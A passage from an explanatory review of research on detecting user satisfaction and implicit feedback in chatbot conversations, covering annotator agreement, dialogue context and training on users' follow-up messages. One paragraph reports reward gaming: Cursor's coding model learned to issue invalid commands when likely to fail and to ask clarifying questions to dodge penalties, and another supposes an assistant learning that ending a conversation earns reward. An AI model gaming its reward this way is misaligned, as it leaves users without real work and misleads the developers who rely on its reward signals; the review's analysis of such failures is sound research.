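No model in the study received more than one earlier message from the user or one from the assistant. In the failed booking chat, the user insists on Friday in the previous message, and the assistant fails to understand this in its last reply. Either message would help a model distinguish this "OK, thanks" from the one in the booked chat. But the study doesn't show whether it would also help to know that the assistant had already failed twice before that. The ChatGPT conversations were also open-ended, and Saito and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to assistants with a specific task.

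Some evidence suggests that dissatisfaction lasts beyond one message. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found dissatisfaction in 40% of user messages from sessions in which users challenged an AI coding agent's report of its work, compared with 18% of ordinary user messages. Without each user's first challenge, the figure for the challenged sessions was still 31%. About half the messages in those sessions were neutral, so a model that read only one of these could easily miss that the user had complained shortly before.

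Other dissatisfied users write nothing. Saito and colleagues had to drop 50 of the original 157 English dialogues because they ended right after the response the user had marked. Any method that relies on the user's next message will miss these users. Their silence could also bias a comparison between assistants, since an assistant that made people quit immediately would receive fewer complaints than one that led them to keep trying.

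### How often do users give feedback?

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for implicit feedback in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who received free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare language models, often by testing them with odd or difficult requests.

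The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled each user message after the first. Users give positive feedback by praising the previous response, and can give negative feedback by rephrasing the request, saying the response was wrong, explaining how to correct it, or asking for something missing. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, their agreement on whether a message was positive feedback, negative feedback or neither had a kappa of 0.74.

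| Position of the user's message | Feedback in LMSYS | Feedback in WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

By this count, nearly every message late in a conversation is feedback, and most of that feedback is negative. The LMSYS figures are probably too high for the whole collection, because the conversations came from an earlier study that had selected messages with feedback.

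*WildReward* (2026) found far less feedback in WildChat than Liu and colleagues did. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% were neutral and 17% negative. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative feedback, while *WildReward* classes related follow-up questions as neutral. But these questions were only 14% of the neutral messages, and reclassifying all of them would raise the share of feedback to about 30%, still far below Liu and colleagues' figure. The rest of the difference must come from how the two studies chose and judged their messages. "Could you label the y-axis?" can be a complaint that the label was missing or simply a request for the next step, and researchers who tend to favor different readings will get very different totals.

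GPT-4o-mini also struggled with this judgement when Liu and colleagues gave it whole conversations and asked it to label every user message after the first. Its precision was 61% and its recall 36%, so it missed nearly two-thirds of the feedback that people had found. It correctly judged whether a message was feedback only 42% of the time, which is less accurate than labelling every message as feedback. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but here too, access to the full dialogue history was not enough.

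### Training on what users write next

Developers could use implicit feedback to train an assistant as well as to evaluate it. The simplest method raises the probability of responses that users praised and lowers the probability of those they criticised. Liu and colleagues also wanted to use the content of the criticism. If a user asks for a plot and then asks for a label on the y-axis, the model could learn to include the label the first time.

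They therefore gave GPT-4o-mini the original request, the criticised response and the user's criticism, and asked it for a better response. They trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, to give the improved response to the original request. For comparison, they trained other copies on new responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote without the criticism, either for requests that had drawn criticism or for randomly chosen requests.

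The table shows results for models trained on WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-part questions, while WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers to both, and higher scores are better.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Encourage praised responses, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
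| New responses to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New responses to criticised requests | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New responses that use the criticism | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Much of the improvement comes from copying a stronger model, since even new responses to random requests helped. The difference between the last row and the row for random requests is the fairest measure of what the feedback added. By this measure, using the criticism raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score by 0.67 points and Mistral's by 0.36. On WildBench, it lowered Vicuna's score by 5 points and Mistral's by 24. When the training conversations came from LMSYS, the criticism did not help Mistral on MT-Bench either.

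Liu and colleagues suggest that short questions leave out a lot, so a model benefits from learning what people tend to want. The requests in WildBench are more precise, and a model trained to infer unstated preferences may follow the instructions less closely. This explanation fits the training, in which the model had to produce the y-axis label in reply to a request that never mentioned it. That helps if most people want the label, but it also teaches the model to add things nobody asked for.

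A second experiment supports this explanation. An automatic judge compared responses written with the user's criticism to responses written without it. It preferred those written with the criticism in 19% of cases when it saw only the original request, and in 48% when it also saw the criticism. The criticism had changed the responses in ways that looked wrong for the original request, and they were no better even for someone who knew what the user wanted. Errors by the feedback detector probably also made the training data worse.

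### What a misread "thanks" would teach an assistant

*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of messages to ChatGPT, classifies "ok thank you!" as appreciation and notes that such messages often come at the end of a successful exchange. This describes the typical case reasonably well, but a training system that applied it to every case would reward the assistant's previous reply even when the exchange had failed.

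In the failed booking chat, this would reward the worst reply. The offers of a table for two and of seats on Saturday both drew corrections, so they would count as failures. The assistant's reply that it couldn't find a restaurant called Friday drew "OK, thanks", so it would count as a success. Yet the first two replies at least offered a table, while the third made the user give up. An assistant trained on many such chats could learn that ending the conversation is better than getting most of the request right.

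In the invented set of 100 identical messages, a system that treated every "OK, thanks" as praise would reward 100 replies, including 40 where the user was giving up. If it counted the message as praise only after a successful answer, it would reward 60 replies and be wrong about five. Reading the history would therefore cut the share of undeserved rewards from 40% to about 8%. But a system that treated every "thanks" after several corrections as resignation could make the opposite mistake, penalizing a reply that had finally solved the problem.

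Even a correctly interpreted message can be bad training data. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read these requests, they saw that users tended to praise the model for answering requests it should have refused. *WildReward* reports the opposite case, in which users complained after a model correctly refused a sensitive question. The users' satisfaction or dissatisfaction is real in both cases, but a developer may not want the model to act on it.

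Cursor, which makes a code editor, already trains its coding model on how users respond. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns these responses into rewards and can release a new version of the model every five hours. In a test on users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%, and the model's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the user's code.

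The model also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor had at first discarded cases with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue one when it would probably fail otherwise. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues changed the rewards to stop both behaviors.

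Dissatisfied messages could become less frequent because users are happier or because they have stopped bothering to complain. For a coding assistant, a useful check is whether its edits stay in the code, since this does not depend on what the user writes. For a booking assistant, the equivalent would be whether the user has the reservation they asked for.

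## Who supplies the satisfaction labels, and what limit they set

A reservation record shows whether the user got the table, but not whether they were satisfied. Someone has to rate their satisfaction, and researchers score a satisfaction model by how closely it reproduces those ratings. A model's prediction can therefore fit the conversation well and still score badly if the rater did not see the earlier turns or if another user would have rated the same conversation differently.

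In several of the older collections, the ratings come from people who took no part in the conversation. For *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, 40 hired annotators used a scale from 1 to 5 that defined each grade by what the system had done. A 2 meant that the system understood the request but did not satisfy it in any way, and a 4 meant that it satisfied the request but took extra turns or gave more information than the user wanted. Such ratings measure the system's performance more than anyone's feelings, since a response that turned down a request would still get a 2 if the user didn't mind.

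### Annotators who see only part of the conversation

Reading long dialogues is tiring, so researchers often show annotators just a few turns. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, tested how this affects the labels. They showed annotators system replies from 40 film-recommendation dialogues with none, some or all of the earlier turns. Three annotators judged each reply's relevance, meaning whether the recommended film fitted the user's request. In a separate task, three annotators judged how useful the reply was to the user.

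Annotators who saw no earlier turns gave more favourable ratings on both questions. They had no evidence against a reply and seem to have given it the benefit of the doubt. In the failed booking chat, the user asks for Friday and, in a later message, repeats that four people are coming. The next reply offers four seats on Saturday, which would look fine to someone who had seen only that later message.

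Siro and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the annotators agreed. For two people, the formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each call 60% of the replies relevant. They would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58.

| Earlier turns shown | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
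|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Some | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Agreement on relevance rose steadily as annotators saw more of the dialogue. This is because users in these dialogues tend to say early on what kind of film they want, so annotators who saw more could judge the reply against that request instead of guessing it.

The usefulness task differed in that annotators also saw the user's next message. This message often shows what the user thought of the recommendation, so agreement was fairly high even without earlier turns. But the earlier turns sometimes conflicted with the next message. For example, the system might recommend a film the user had already mentioned, and the user might then say they would watch it. An annotator who went by the reaction would call the recommendation useful, while one who went by the earlier turns might say it added nothing. With only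 40 dialogues, chance could also account for part of the drop in agreement from 0.68 to 0.56.

The amount of context changed the labels as well as the agreement. Relevance labels from annotators who saw no earlier turns matched those from annotators who saw all of them in 61% of cases. For usefulness, the figure was 15%, below the roughly 33% expected from picking among the three grades at random. A model that read the whole dialogue and judged usefulness as people do would score very poorly against labels from annotators who saw no earlier turns.

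Siro and colleagues also found a simple remedy, which was to show annotators the user's original request with the reply, but nothing else from earlier in the dialogue. Kappa was then 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness. Agreement was lower with summaries by GPT-4 (0.60 and 0.63), and annotators remarked that the summaries did not convey the user's emotion. However, the experiment had no ratings from the users themselves, so it can't show which version brought annotators' ratings closest to the users' own views.

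### How much a single rating is worth

Outside raters disagree a good deal even when they read the full conversation. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected about five ratings for each of 200 dialogues from the same film collection. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the dialogues:

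reliability = dialogue variance / (dialogue variance + rater variance + remaining variance)

One person's satisfaction rating had a reliability of 0.30. Averaging about five ratings raised it to 0.69, because differences between raters partly cancel out. Müller and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to some raters being consistently stricter than others.

These numbers limit a model's measured performance. If a model predicted exactly how satisfying raters find each dialogue on average, its predictions would correlate with the ratings at the square root of the reliability, which is about 0.55 for single ratings and 0.83 for averages of five. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore be close to the limit with one rating per dialogue, but well below it with five. To exceed the limit, a model would need information about the individual rater.

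People can disagree about which of two conversations is more satisfying, even though comparing conversations might seem to avoid the problem of strict and lenient raters. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators judged which of two systems the user would find more satisfying, and they agreed on only 47% of 175 pairs, with a kappa of 0.19. Two language-model judges agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with each other, 59% of the time on average, partly because the annotators called 22% of the comparisons a tie and the models rarely did. This higher agreement is not evidence that the models can predict what satisfies users, because the study checked them only against annotators who were not the users.

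### When the users rate the same conversations

In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) measured how far outside annotators differ from users in judging satisfaction with a Chinese search service. Fifty-one people brought their own questions to a chat in which a human with a search engine played the system. They rated each reply and then the whole conversation from 0 to 4. Outside annotators, in groups of three, read the same conversations and tried to take the user's point of view.

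The median of the three annotators' ratings matched the user's rating exactly in 33% of conversations and 39% of single turns. Much of the disagreement was over whether the user was satisfied or very satisfied. Merging these two grades raised the figures to 62% and 68%, but outside annotators still misjudged more than a third of the conversations.

Discussion increased the annotators' agreement with one another much more than their agreement with the users. After they saw each other's ratings and revised their own, their kappa for whole conversations rose from −0.13 to 0.40, but exact matches with the users rose only from 33% to 36%. Annotators may therefore agree closely with one another and still produce labels that are far from what the users felt.

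Disagreement among annotators can be useful information. When all three annotators agreed on whether a conversation was satisfactory, the user agreed with them 91% of the time. When they split two to one, the user agreed with the lone annotator in 36% of cases. Researchers often take a majority vote, which makes unanimous and split labels look equally certain.

Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations in which the two sides' ratings differed by at least two grades. In 29 of them, the user gave the lower rating. The most common complaint was that replies were too short, but three users found them too long, and two said the system was too slow. An onlooker can see how long a reply is without knowing how much patience the user had for it, and the text may not show a delay.

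Strictness explains only part of the gap. Chu and colleagues also tested whether the labels could predict which of two conversations the same user had rated higher. Comparing ratings from the same user removes differences between strict and lenient users. Predictions from outside labels were right about 65–70% of the time, compared with about 87% for predictions from the user's own ratings of single turns. This somewhat overstates the advantage of the users' own ratings, because users rated the turns just before rating the whole conversation and probably tried to be consistent.

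Onlookers can also miss that a task has failed. In *GAUGE* (2026), a panel of three people rated 40 conversations as satisfying, but an automatic check of the outcome found that the assistant had failed the task in 23 of them. The failure rate for all the conversations was about the same, so the panel's approval did not indicate whether the task had succeeded.

### What a user's past sessions add

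If people have different standards, a person's earlier ratings should help predict their next one. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* tests this with ratings from the users themselves. Chinese speakers planned meals, gifts, trips and courses of study with an assistant, then rated each of its replies from 1 to 5, with 3 or below counted as dissatisfied.

To predict a user's ratings for one type of task, a language model first reads that user's rated conversations about the other types. It writes a short "memory" of how the user scores, covering their average rating, the format they prefer and what separates a 3 from a 4 or a 4 from a 5. The model then uses this memory and the current conversation to rate the reply. Finally, the program adjusts the predicted ratings to match the spread of the user's past ratings.

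The table gives results for 90 users. Weighted kappa counts large differences between ratings more heavily than small ones.

| Method | Weighted kappa | F1 for dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a general scoring guide | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Language model with SPUR-style criteria | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Ratings the user gave to similar past replies | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Language model with the user's memory | 0.36 | 0.37 |

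The user's past sessions clearly helped. Reusing the user's ratings of similar replies was enough to reach a weighted kappa of 0.30, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowing how generously someone rates replies. The written memory was more useful for finding dissatisfied turns.

The improvement was larger in a smaller test on 20 users. Adding the memory, without adjusting the ratings, raised weighted kappa from 0.07 to 0.28 and F1 for dissatisfied turns from 0.05 to 0.35. But the version without memory did unusually badly in this test, so the comparison on 90 users is a better guide to the size of the gain.

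Even with the memory, the predictions were far from reliable, and past sessions could introduce errors. When one user asked for help with an anniversary gift, the model's output criticised the reply for ignoring travel and language-learning preferences from unrelated sessions.

### Users who seldom give high ratings

If most users are easily pleased, a model trained on everyone's ratings learns mostly from them. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) studies this in 1,300 emotional-support conversations, during which people seeking help had rated their supporter's messages. The paper counts users as a minority if no more than 60% of their ratings were 4 or 5. These users accounted for 18.6% of the conversations.

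Minority users gave a high rating to 44% of messages that addressed their feelings, but 33% of those that asked questions or offered information and advice. For the majority, the figures were 94% and 91%. The minority may care more about which kind of message they receive, although the majority's ratings were so high that they left little room for a difference.

The researchers trained two copies of a language model and assigned each user to the copy that predicted their dialogues better. They then retrained each copy on its assigned users and repeated the process. On the validation data, the best round raised F1, averaged over satisfied and dissatisfied ratings, from 0.55 to 0.76. F1 for dissatisfied ratings rose from 0.29 to 0.80 among minority users but fell from 0.21 to 0.08 among the majority. Each copy had apparently shifted towards predicting the most common rating in its group, which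 raises the average but makes it harder to detect a dissatisfied user among people who are usually satisfied.

The gains were much smaller in the main comparison, where Fu and colleagues used the two copies to guide the training of a single model. Average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.61 in one version and from 0.58 to 0.59 in another. In the second version, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 0.61. Choosing the best round on the validation data had probably inflated the earlier result.

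The definition of a minority is also ambiguous. Someone may give few high ratings because they have strict standards or because they received poor support, and the ratings alone don't show which. Fu and colleagues inferred the groups from the dialogues they were studying. A record of the same person's ratings across many sessions, like the one in the personalised benchmark, would be better evidence of a lasting difference in standards.

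### Three causes of error

A model may disagree with a satisfaction label because either the model or the annotator lacked context. If the model did not receive the turn in which the user asked for Friday, a representation that includes that turn could correct the error. But if the annotator did not see that turn, improving the model would only increase the disagreement, and the remedy is to collect the label again and show the annotator the earlier turns.

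Differences between users are another cause, and a better representation of the current conversation can't remove them. Suppose 100 people have the failed booking chat word for word, and 70 are dissatisfied while 30 don't much mind and count as satisfied. As with the 100 identical messages, a model given only the transcript can't average more than 70 correct predictions. Suppose the model is also given each user's past ratings, which were lenient for 40 users and strict for 60, and that 25 of the lenient users and 5 of the strict ones are satisfied this time. It could then predict satisfaction for the lenient users and dissatisfaction for the strict ones, and make 25 + 55 = 80 correct predictions.

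Individual preferences seem to matter often. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to sort users' criticisms of chatbot replies. The model classified only 48% as containing something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. One user asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. The request did not reveal this preference, though a record of past sessions might have.

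The remaining cause is satisfaction or dissatisfaction that the user never expresses. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) includes the category "The Walkaway", in which a conversation ends without a solution and the user never explicitly signals failure. A booking chat would fit if the user got one unhelpful answer, wrote "OK, thanks" and left.

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes a different case, in which the user doesn't notice the assistant's mistake and may even thank the assistant. A user who doesn't know that their table is booked for the wrong day is satisfied when the chat ends. A model that predicted satisfaction here would be correct, even though the task failed.

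Saito and colleagues cite psychological research indicating that people may be more willing to complain to software than to another person. Yet their models detected dissatisfaction only moderately well, and they conclude that messages do not consistently reflect what users feel.

When users do say what is wrong, they often supply information that a model could not have worked out. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked language models to improve replies that real users had criticised. Without seeing the criticism, a large model fixed 70% of the problems and a small model fixed 26%. With the criticism, they fixed 89% and 53%. The exact figures are uncertain because, on these conversations, the automatic check of whether a problem was fixed agreed poorly with a human check (kappa 0.24). But the pattern was the same for errors that the researchers had inserted, where the two checks agreed well (0.81).

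If a user's reaction left no trace in the text, no representation of the text can reveal it, though other evidence sometimes can, such as a cancelled reservation or a second attempt to book the same table.
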